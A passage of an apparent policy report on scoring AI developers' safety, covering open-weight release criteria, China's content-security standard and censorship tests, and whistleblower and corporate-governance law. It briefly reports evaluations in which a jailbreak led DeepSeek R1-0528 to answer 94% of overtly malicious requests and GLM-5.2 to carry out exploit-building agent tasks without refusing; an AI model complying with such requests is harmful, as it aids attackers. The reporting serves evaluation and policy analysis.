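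A developer can still learn about flaws after release if people have somewhere to report them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains how to report a security problem and when the company will treat research as authorised. Users have opened threads with titles such as "Behavioral problems" on GLM-5.3's public Hugging Face discussion page, which is useful but doesn't oblige anyone to reply.

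Monitoring modified copies is harder. GLM-5.3's page lists 3 further-trained versions and 37 compressed ones, few enough for Z.ai to test the popular ones, but Z.ai cannot see copies that people share elsewhere or keep private. Developers can hide an identifying mark in a model, but Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as compression can make current marks undetectable. Monitoring matters because modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children.

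Corrections help only the people who install them, so a developer also has to tell hosts and users about them. That is a large job for a popular model such as gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

| Criterion | Full credit | Partial credit | Evidence that it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Early access with tests that could stop the release, and published findings | A delay without published findings | Plausible but largely untested |
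| Licence | Forbids serious misuse and protects safety research | Does one of these | Weak against misuse |
| Documentation | Training data, safety tests and known dangers | Mainly capability scores | Indirect, through outside scrutiny |
| Safety tools | Filters tested with the model, and instructions for safe use | Filters without test results | Useful against accidents, little use against determined misusers |
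| Reports of flaws | A private channel, a deadline for replies and protection for researchers | A public forum or an address | Helps to find flaws; effect on harm unknown |
| Modified copies | Regular published tests of the most popular ones | A list of known copies | Weak, because many copies are out of sight |
| Corrected versions | A fix, an explanation and notices to hosts and users | A new version without an explanation | Helps only those who update |

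A developer that does none of the things listed in a row should get no credit for that row. Given the evidence, the licence should count for much less than a worst-case test.

### How recent releases compare

OpenAI's gpt-oss and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 are useful to compare because the companies focused on different parts of the release. OpenAI describes its tests in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and in a separate paper by Wallace and colleagues. The grades for GLM-5.3 are based on its model card and accounts of its launch.

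| Criterion | gpt-oss (August 2025) | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Partial: described, but the halving of biology data had no clear effect | None on the model card |
| Worst-case testing | Full: altered versions tested in biology and cyber | Partial: cyber scores for the released version only |
| Outside review | Partial: SecureBio helped test biology, OpenAI tested cyber itself | Partial: security partners tested it, but the card has no results from them |
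| Written threshold | Partial: a defined danger level, but an overall judgement decides | None at release |
| Staged access | None reported | Partial: hosted service first, weights later |
| Documentation | Full | Partial: 16 capability benchmarks, no safety tests |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the worst-case tests and concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach the company's "High" danger level in either area. Z.ai's card has no equivalent, but it does report that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" and gives scores on three cyber benchmarks. Z.ai deserves some credit for disclosing this, even though it presents the scores as achievements.

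Some of Z.ai's zeros may be out of date or too harsh. Three Z.ai employees contributed to the guide with the three release zones, which appeared in November 2026, though its recommendations do not bind the company. The GLM-5.3 card refers readers to the technical report for the earlier GLM-5, and a rater should check that report for an account of data filtering before giving a zero.

Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, is a third case. The company's policy, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, promises robust safety tests, staged releases and support for defenders. The company published it at the end of July 2026, about two weeks after Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Inkling's full weights were available. Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than he expects from American laboratories and wrote that its training-data document had "almost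 nothing of interest in it". A rater should grade Inkling on what the company did before release and apply the policy to its next model.

Other releases leave gaps too. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned safety-related selection of training data, only that for gpt-oss reported tests of altered versions, and none described staged access or ways to trace copies. The researchers add that a developer may have taken steps it did not document, and that they did not intend their table as a scorecard.

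### Effort and safety

If full credit is worth one point and partial credit half a point, gpt-oss gets 3.5 out of 6 in the comparison above and GLM-5.3 gets 2. Neither score measures how dangerous the model is. GLM-5.3 is far better at cyberattacks than gpt-oss was, and would be even if Z.ai had earned every point. Critics can fairly object that such criteria reward effort, and that a company could meet all of them and still release a model it should have kept private.

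Raters should give credit for results wherever possible. OpenAI described its data filter well but loses half a point because the part it measured made no clear difference. Raters could also use the worst-case test to cap the total score. If an altered version of the model crosses the threshold and the developer publishes the weights anyway, good documentation and prompt replies to flaw reports should not lift the grade above that cap. The same cap should apply to a highly capable model that nobody has tested.

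Raters can also download an open-weight model, hire specialists to alter it and see whether the developer's published results hold up, which they can't do with a closed model. Doing this for every release would be expensive, but a rater could test one or two a year without warning. Developers would then have a reason to report their results honestly and to avoid superficial safeguards, which might fail publicly.

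The objection still has some force, because a worst-case test can miss abilities that someone discovers later, and nobody knows how much harm several of the criteria prevent. Researchers could test whether the grades predict anything by attacking a range of released models and comparing the results with their developers' scores. They would need many more releases with published worst-case tests than Casper and colleagues found.

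## Content security in China: when censorship and safety share a test

Chinese regulators expect companies that offer a chatbot to the public to test it for a long list of forbidden outputs. The aim is content security, which means keeping illegal or politically prohibited material out of the model's output. Safety raters elsewhere also worry about some items on the list, such as leaks of personal data and abuse of ethnic groups, but generally not about others, such as harm to China's national image. A rater therefore has to decide how much of a Chinese developer's good test record counts as evidence of safety.

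### What the national standard tests

The tests come from the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it, alongside universities and government bodies. It applies to services offered to the public through an app or an API, and it supports the government's registration of them. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups.

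| Group | Risks | What it covers | Shared with safety criteria elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, other illegal content | Partly |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other grounds | Mostly |
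| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, trade secrets, business ethics, unfair competition, other violations | Partly |
| Violations of personal rights | 7 | Privacy, personal information, reputation, honour, use of someone's likeness, physical and mental health, other rights | Mostly |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance | Partly |

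The first group mixes politics with ordinary safety. Many democracies also ban incitement to terrorism, but few would ask a chatbot to protect the national image. "False and harmful information" could mean a fake cancer cure or a true report that the government denies, depending on who applies the rule. There is also no single Western list to compare the group with. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, which American law protects. Artificial Analysis leaves ideological preference out of its safety index.

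The standard's reference methods call for three banks of test questions, which the developer updates at least once a month.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
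| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The first bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and 20 on each of the others. Because the pass mark is an average over all the questions, a model can pass even if it does very badly in one category. For example, if a bank of 2,000 questions has only 50 on terrorism, a model that gave forbidden answers to all 50 but made no other mistakes would score 97.5%. The refusal test has the same weakness, because one category may account for only 20 of its 500 questions.

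The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering. This makes the test more relevant to open-weight models than a test of a hosted service would be, because the behaviour it measures stays in the published weights unless someone trains it away. The standard also requires developers to reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and to filter what remains. Under the reference methods, people then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and 96% must be clean.

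The 31 risks do not include help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, or an AI system escaping human control. An assessor could put some weapons questions under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", but the list does not require developers to find out how much their models could help a capable attacker. In its *Translation Snapshot* (2025), CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, attributes such standards to Chinese leaders' concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET also questions how closely companies will follow them as they rush to build new models.

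### How one refusal gets two verdicts

Suppose a user asks what happened around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and the model declines to answer. A Chinese assessor could count the refusal as correct, reasoning that an answer might undermine social stability. An evaluator looking for censorship would count it as a fault, because the question is factual and a truthful answer puts nobody in danger.

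A model that refused every political question would fail the Chinese test, because the bank of questions it should answer has to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A developer therefore has good reason to train its model to answer many sensitive questions in an approved way. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes similar behavior in DeepSeek's R1-0528, which consistently gave template answers in the language of state media. That model came out in May 2025, before the standard took effect but after the standards committee had published the underlying guidance in February 2024.

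Refusals are still common. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, published by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, summarises a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* study that tested nine models on 145 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused 30–60% of the time and the Western ones 0–3%. A test that counts only refusals would miss that the Chinese models' answers were shorter and sometimes disputed the question's premise, left out key information or invented facts.

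### What the US government measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tried to measure the answers as well. Its first study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, most of them about capability. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models on a set of questions that Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes as politically sensitive.

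The underlying rates are less dramatic than the ratio. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones agreed with misleading party talking points.

In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot. They included a "CCP alignment score", the share of the party's talking points on a question that the model's answer agrees with, averaged across questions. If evaluators list four talking points and the answer agrees with one, the score for that question is 25%. A refusal that agrees with none would score zero, so a rater needs the refusal rate too. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and it was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, and it warns readers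 not to compare these scores with the September ones.

CAISI's later assessments contain much less about politics. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covers capability and cost, and its 2026 reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no alignment score.

CAISI's results up to December 2025 don't show censorship increasing with every new Chinese model. The most censored Chinese model it had tested was still R1-0528, although DeepSeek's V3.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking were newer. But the American think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that ideological alignment with the party "is deepening with every new model". *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, published by the American outlet Just Security, argues for restrictions on Chinese models and attributes a similar finding to CAISI.

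Evaluators also disagree about whether language matters. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers gave three Chinese chatbots more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin, which is hard to reconcile with Kimi's 26% and 7%. One possible reason is that a chatbot may have filters that a downloaded model lacks. The two tests also used different questions and scoring methods.

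Other developers can remove the censorship when they develop a model further. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model denied that there was any evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A model that researchers had trained from it answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". A score for a developer's model may therefore give little information about a product that another company builds on it.

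CAISI works for a government that openly competes with China. Its tasks include looking for malign foreign influence in rival countries' models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced its DeepSeek study by saying that "American AI dominates". This affected what CAISI chose to count, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. Its test counts only Communist Party narratives, so a model that repeated misleading claims by the US government wouldn't lose points for them.

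When the Chinese magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* translated the CNAS report, it made a broader complaint about the motives behind it. In a preface that Huxiu republished in *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the editors say the report comes from confrontational thinking and uses "security threats" to lobby for suppressing China. They urge readers to treat it critically, but they don't discuss the alignment scores or offer competing measurements.

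### How Chinese experts define safety

In September 2025, the committee that administers GB/T 45654 and China's computer emergency response centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which gives a much broader account of AI risk than that standard. Companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, explain that the framework is not binding but may show which technical standards are coming.

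The framework covers nearly thirty risks, including the ones missing from the standard's list. It warns that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and it recommends keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. To address loss of control, it proposes that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It also acknowledges that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Its remedy is stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

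Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the first version of the framework, a year earlier, had already mentioned AI developing self-awareness beyond human control. But Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the new version's fuller treatment of such risks one of the most important changes, because it brought existential risk into policy. In commentary reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory says that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. An official who groups these goals together might not distinguish sharply between stopping political unrest and stopping a rogue AI system.

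Other Chinese researchers use different criteria. Li, Qi and Fang (2025), in *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究*, propose assessing generative AI by how faithful its outputs are, how far society depends on it and how well the authorities can manage it. They test the framework on a medical assistant, where wrong answers matter more than political ones. CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025. It rated nine of them medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Most of CAICT's published results are anonymous, which limits their use to a rater.

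Western institutions don't share one idea of safety either. Lutnick treated dependence on foreign AI as a danger in itself, whereas the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is mainly concerned with large-scale harm from any country's models. FLI's reviewers criticised Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek for "complete passivity" in leaving existential safety to government guidance. The seven reviewers included Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, so the panel wasn't made up entirely of outsiders, although his grades aren't public.

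Sheehan and Singer expect control over political content to remain the priority in China's binding rules, but the broader framework could change what developers test. The committee published a draft plan for standards within four months of the framework's first version, and ten days after the second version it began recruiting organisations to write a standard for grading AI risks. If a later standard requires question banks on weapons, raters will learn far more about severe risks from a Chinese compliance record than they can now.

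### Whether the work carries over to severe risks

In principle, some of the skills that companies develop for censorship should also help with safety, provided the companies apply them to the relevant dangers. A company that already filters prohibited content from its training data has the staff and software to filter out virology papers too, and it could add questions about weapons to its question banks. Filtering of this kind has worked fairly well in experiments on specialised science.

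R1-0528's results suggest that training a model to censor political topics heavily doesn't by itself make it hard to misuse. It was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, yet when evaluators used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), it answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in some respects. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when evaluators used jailbreaks. But it never refused when they asked it to work as an agent on 10 tasks that involved building software exploits. It gave full answers to sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also attempted offensive cyber work without its safeguards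 stopping it, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

As in Artificial Analysis's index, GLM-5.2 ran as bare weights while the American models had their filters on, so these results are weak evidence about Z.ai's content-security system as a whole. Chinese developers also differ enough to suggest that each company's own choices matter more than the national standard they share.

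*Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, lists both Chinese propaganda and easy access to dangerous information among the problems with exported Chinese models. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which funded the work, has an obvious interest in foreign influence. Still, finding both problems together fits CAISI's results for DeepSeek, which was strict about politics but permissive about crime.

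Researchers could test the carry-over directly by training three copies of one model: the first with no safety training, the second on the standard's 31 risks, and the third on those risks plus weapons and cyberattacks. They would then give all three the same dangerous requests. Content-security training would deserve some credit for reducing severe risks if the second copy refused nearly as many requests as the third, but none if it refused no more than the first.

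### Five ways to score the same record

Suppose a developer's assessors ask its model 300 questions that it should refuse. Of these, 120 are political and 180 concern dangers that raters elsewhere also recognise, such as terrorism and ethnic hatred. The model refuses 119 of the political questions and 167 of the others, for a total of 286, or 95.3%, which passes. Its refusal rate on the shared dangers is 92.8%, which would fail on its own, so the model passes only because it refuses nearly all the political questions.

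The developer also keeps its question banks up to date, filters its training data and employs people to monitor the service. It has never tested the model for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. When an outside evaluator asks 100 factual questions about Chinese politics, the model refuses to answer or gives a misleading answer on 40.

A rater's content safety criterion is worth 10 points. A refusal rate of at least 95% earns all 10, a rate from 90% up to 95% earns 5, and anything lower earns nothing.

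| Treatment of the record | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the whole compliance system | 95.3% refused | 10 |
| Credit only the shared categories | 92.8% refused | 5 |
| Credit the testing machinery, whatever its aims | Fixed award for question banks, filters and monitors | 3 |
| Give no credit | None | 0 |
| Credit the shared categories and deduct for censorship | 5, minus 1 for every 10 factual questions refused or answered misleadingly | 1 |

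The arguments for full credit are good reasons to excuse the company for censoring, but they don't show that the censorship makes anyone safer. Every country forbids some speech, and a rater who accepts Germany's list but not China's is making a political choice. A Chinese company also can't ignore its own regulator. But in this example, full credit hides the model's weaker performance on terrorism.

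Counting only the shared categories lets a rater compare developers in different countries on harms that most people recognise. This is difficult because the rater has to split entries such as "false and harmful information" question by question. The rater should sort each question by how dangerous its answer would be, and a second rater who knows Chinese law and politics should check the sorting.

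The reason to credit a developer for working data filters and a team of testers is that they let it respond quickly when it learns of a new danger, while a developer without them has to start from nothing. A few points seem reasonable, but only a few, since R1-0528 shows how little such work may do against misuse. On a criterion about weapons, the developer should get no points until its tests cover weapons.

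A rater concerned only with catastrophic risks could fairly give no credit, because none of the 300 questions measures those risks. In a wider index such as FLI's, a rater who gave no credit would be ignoring real work on discrimination and terrorism.

Scoring censorship as a harm puts users' interests first. People increasingly learn about the world from chatbots, and a false answer about a detention camp may mislead someone in Brazil as easily as someone in Beijing. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's first study, so the effects reach well beyond China. To be fair to all developers, a rater who deducts points for the Chinese government's narratives also has to test for those of the US government, the EU and the companies themselves, but CAISI's method covers only the Chinese government's. Even with a fair test, the one point in the table would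 combine a decent refusal rate with serious censorship, and a reader could not tell it from the score of a developer that barely tests its model.

The rater would do better to give the 5 points for the shared categories and print the censorship result next to them as a separate figure. A buyer who wants a coding assistant may not care about the censorship figure, while a school or a newspaper probably will. The standard's disclosure rules don't require developers to publish their test results, so the rater would have to ask for results by category. If the developer refuses and its weights are public, the rater can download the model and run the test questions on it.

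## Company structure and whistleblower criteria under different legal systems

A sixth of the composite score in the AI Safety Index comes from governance and accountability. This domain concerns who in a company can put safety ahead of profit, and whether employees can report a danger without losing their jobs. Both depend heavily on national law. FLI uses four indicators:

- Company structure and mandate covers legally binding arrangements that let a company favour safety over short-term profit.
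- Whistleblowing policy transparency covers how much of the company's reporting policy outsiders can read.
- Whistleblowing policy quality is FLI's own score, from 0 to 10, on 29 items such as anonymous channels and deadlines for replies.
- Reporting culture and track record covers what happened to people who raised concerns, and whether the company uses contracts that forbid criticism.

Insiders often see problems that outsiders can't. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) reports that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Dangerous AI models may be harder to recognise than fraud, so these figures are only a rough guide to what whistleblowers would uncover at AI developers.

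| Company | Legal structure | Public whistleblower policy | Policy quality | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, with a trust that selects directors | Yes | 5.7 | B |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | Yes | 5.4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | For-profit, part of Google | Code of conduct only | 5.6 | C- |
| Meta | For-profit | Harassment policy and code of conduct | 4.7 | D+ |
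| Alibaba Cloud | For-profit | Code of ethics only | 0.5 | D- |
| xAI | Former benefit corporation, now owned by SpaceX | No | 1.0 | F |
| Mistral | For-profit | No | 0.5 | F |
| DeepSeek | For-profit | No | 0.0 | F |
| Z.ai | For-profit | No | 0.0 | F |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind scored about as well on quality because it described its arrangements in FLI's survey. Z.ai answered the survey but skipped the whistleblowing questions. FLI gave a 0 for any item it had no information on, so a low score can mean a bad policy or one FLI had not seen. (Mistral's printed item scores average about 0.1, not 0.5.) No company got any points for checking whether retaliation follows an investigation, or for having an outsider certify its system.

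### Corporate forms in the United States, France and China

FLI worries that an ordinary for-profit structure may legally compel managers to put shareholders' returns first. It names the public benefit corporation, a form in American state law, as one remedy. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This allows directors to prioritize safety but does little to force them to, because only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares.

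A company can also give up benefit corporation status quietly. xAI became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023 and gave up the status in May 2024. FLI reports that the company still described itself as one in court a year later.

Anthropic's trust is a stronger arrangement. Its five members have no financial stake in the company, and over time they gain the power to choose a majority of the board. Stockholders can still change the arrangement if a large enough majority agrees.

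Since 2019, French law has required every company's managers to act in the company's own interest while considering the social and environmental effects of its business. The closest French form to a public benefit corporation is the *société à mission* (company with a mission), which writes social and environmental objectives into its articles. A committee that includes at least one employee monitors these objectives, and an independent body also checks the company's progress. If the company fails to meet its objectives, a court can order it to stop using the label, but neither the committee nor the independent body can halt a product release.

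China has no close equivalent. Under the 2023 revision of the Company Law, directors owe duties of loyalty and diligence to the company. Another article requires companies to consider employees, consumers, the environment and the public interest, but gives the public no specific way to enforce this. Alibaba's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so Cayman law governs its directors' duties, although its mainland subsidiaries follow Chinese law.

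A rater who gives points only for the American form would miss these differences. But the French and Chinese duties are vague, and neither gives anyone outside management the power over directors that Anthropic's trust has.

### Party organisations and state shareholders

FLI's entries on company structure for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud consist of the words "For-profit company" and leave out two ways the Chinese state and the Communist Party can influence a private business.

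The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any company with at least three full party members, and China's Company Law requires companies to support its activities. In a private company, this organisation is supposed to promote party policy and make sure the business obeys the law, but it has no general legal veto over products. In a state-owned company, it has a formal leading role and discusses major decisions.

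The state can also own shares. Local government funds have invested in Z.ai, for example. Such funds usually want to build up local industry, so they may be impatient for new models. In other cases, a state fund takes about 1% of a subsidiary along with special rights, such as a board seat. A fund linked to China's internet regulator took a stake of this size in an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. The regulator is mainly interested in such businesses because of online content, so a director it appoints may care more about prohibited posts than about testing models for bioweapons knowledge.

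A party secretary or state-appointed director could in principle act as a safety check, since either might hear about a danger early and alert the authorities. Chinese authorities can override shareholders. In November 2020 they halted a huge share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. But regulators used their ordinary powers to do this, much as the US Commerce Department did when it ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

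No party organisation or state shareholder is publicly known to have delayed an AI model because of a severe risk. Neither is independent of the state, which matters if the state wants the dangerous model. A rater should therefore record these arrangements but give them no points until there is evidence that someone has the authority to stop a dangerous release and would use it. The same test is fair for Anthropic's trust, which has also never publicly blocked a release.

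### Who may report, about what and to whom

Whistleblower laws are easier to compare than corporate forms because they all cover the same few issues. The main European law is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, which each member state implements through its own legislation. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, has a whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces in full. China has no general whistleblower law, only scattered provisions.

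| Question | EU directive | SB 53 and California labour law | Chinese law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and job applicants | Employees who work on critical safety risks; other employees for breaches of the law | Workers on workplace safety; anyone on network security; users on generative AI services |
| About what? | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Catastrophic risks, even if lawful; breaches of the law | Breaches of the particular statute |
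| To whom? | The company or a public authority; the public in some cases | The company, the state Attorney General or a federal authority | Usually the responsible regulator |
| What if the employer retaliates? | Compensation and interim court orders; the employer must justify its action | Court orders, damages and legal fees; the employer must prove an independent reason | For unlawful dismissal, reinstatement or double severance pay |

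The EU directive covers more people, but it protects reports of a danger only if the danger involves a breach of EU law or defeats that law's purpose. France also covers threats to the general interest. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the directive that protection for reports about the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. They add that some member states have implemented the directive poorly, and that it may not cover risks from models a company uses only internally.

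SB 53 also covers lawful dangers, but only those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue. The law leaves out contractors, who often do safety testing. A California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the changes to the bill. In the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, one critic says the provisions were "winnowed down" to certain staff and certain threats.

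FLI told its reviewers that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers. This is broadly right for AI, but some narrower protections exist. China's Work Safety Law forbids employers from firing workers or cutting their pay for reporting workplace safety problems. The Cybersecurity Law bars officials from revealing who reported a threat. Market regulators can pay up to 1 million yuan for reports of serious violations in fields such as food and medicine. These measures probably would not protect a researcher who reported that a chatbot could help someone make a virus.

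Other Chinese laws make reporting riskier. An employer can dismiss someone for a serious breach of company rules, although it must prove its grounds if the employee challenges the dismissal. The law also defines state secrets broadly, and passing them to foreigners can lead to a long prison sentence. An employee may not know whether a test result on a powerful model counts as a state secret.

The EU's AI Office has opened a channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, workers in the United States can use it for models available in the EU, but the Office cannot protect them from retaliation. A DeepSeek employee could presumably use it too, at the risk of breaking Chinese secrecy law. Reports can have consequences because, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes,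 the Office has been able since August to demand documents and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary and gives employees no legal remedy. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year. According to CSET, the code also expects companies to let staff challenge decisions internally. Mistral has signed the code but has not published its whistleblower policy. The code mentions publication only as one way to make a policy available to staff.

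### Law, policy and practice

Mistral's low score depends on treating a company's published policy as the main evidence of protection. FLI drew its 29 items partly from the EU directive, which binds France. The directive requires member states to guarantee at least ten of the items on which Mistral scored 0, including confidentiality, an acknowledgement within seven days, feedback within three months and a ban on using contracts to waive an employee's rights. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, and Mistral is well above that size. Mistral also says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel.

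Anthropic scored 5.7 overall but 0 on both deadlines, so a Mistral employee in Paris may have stronger rights on those two points than an Anthropic employee. A 0 poorly describes what Mistral's staff are entitled to.

It still makes sense to ask for a published policy. Employees may not know their rights, and a policy can list whom to contact and cover dangers that the law doesn't. For example, FLI gives points for protecting reports that a company has broken its own safety framework, which may not be illegal.

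Laws and policies do not show how a company responds when someone complains. Alibaba promises in its code of ethics not to retaliate. In August 2021, one of its employees publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager, but in November it fired her too, for "spreading false information". It dismissed ten other employees for publicising the case.

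Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy by FLI's measure, but it obtained an emergency arbitration ruling against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir critical of the company. The ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage Meta, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. FLI's reviewers counted this against Meta.

These cases didn't concern AI safety, but they show two ways of silencing staff. Alibaba dismissed an employee under its own rules, while Meta enforced a private contract that Wynn-Williams had signed when she left. American firms can therefore suppress criticism without help from censors. In the American case, however, journalists could report freely on the dispute and regulators could challenge such contracts. A US labour board had earlier ruled some of Meta's clauses illegal.

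### What a clean record is worth

FLI's entries on the track records of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral are identical, listing no reported retaliation, no disputes over secrecy agreements and no leaks. Some reviewers thought this left "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that none of the three had a known incident.

How a reviewer scores a clean record can change a grade. If a reviewer weights the four indicators equally and gives DeepSeek nothing for the first three, full marks for the clean record would produce an average of 1.0, which is a D, while no marks would produce an F. DeepSeek and Z.ai both fell from a D in the Future of Life Institute's previous edition to an F in the latest one, although the institute reported no new incident at either company. The reason for the drop isn't public, and the panel had also changed slightly.

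How much a clean record tells a rater depends on how likely retaliation is to become public. Let *p* be the chance, before looking at the record, that a company has retaliated against someone, and let *r* be the chance that outsiders would have heard about it. If nobody has reported anything, and false reports are rare enough to ignore, the chance of hidden retaliation is

*p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)*

Suppose a rater initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has retaliated against a whistleblower. If outsiders would hear about retaliation 80% of the time, a clean record lowers that chance to 8%. If they would hear about it only 10% of the time, a clean record lowers it only to 28%.

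China is closer to the second case for subjects the government considers sensitive. Censors can remove posts, newspapers depend on official tolerance, and employees who talk to foreign reporters take a legal risk. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus, and withdrew the reprimand only after his death. His case could deter someone from warning the public about an AI model.

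The Alibaba case shows that information can still get out. The employee's post spread on the company's internal network and then on Chinese social media, and Alibaba had to respond. But a sexual assault complaint at a private company is less likely to involve state secrets than a warning about a model's cyber abilities, so this one case doesn't make a lack of public warnings about AI safety reassuring.

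A lack of employee complaints should count for more at Mistral, since France has a freer press and stronger whistleblower law. It still shouldn't count for much, because Mistral is young and has far fewer employees than Meta who might have complained. Secrecy agreements can also lower *r* in any country.

Companies in more open countries also accumulate allegations that turn out to be unfounded. FLI lists the case of a Google employee in the UK who said the company had retaliated against her, and notes that a judge later dismissed all her claims. A rater who deducts points for every allegation would penalise companies for operating in countries where people can complain.

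The reviewers don't seem to have given clean records much credit. Alibaba has a documented case of retaliation but got a better domain grade than DeepSeek or Z.ai, perhaps because it at least has a written code. This caution is reasonable for the Chinese companies, but the right entry for a clean record is "unknown", which shouldn't earn points or be reported as evidence of bad conduct.

### Criteria that describe functions

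The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a useful model for writing criteria that work across legal systems. It defines a company's "management body" by its tasks, which are running the company and overseeing those who run it. National law decides whether one board does both or two bodies share the work. Governance criteria for AI developers could follow the same approach:

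| Current indicator | Functional question | Evidence for full credit |
|---|---|---|
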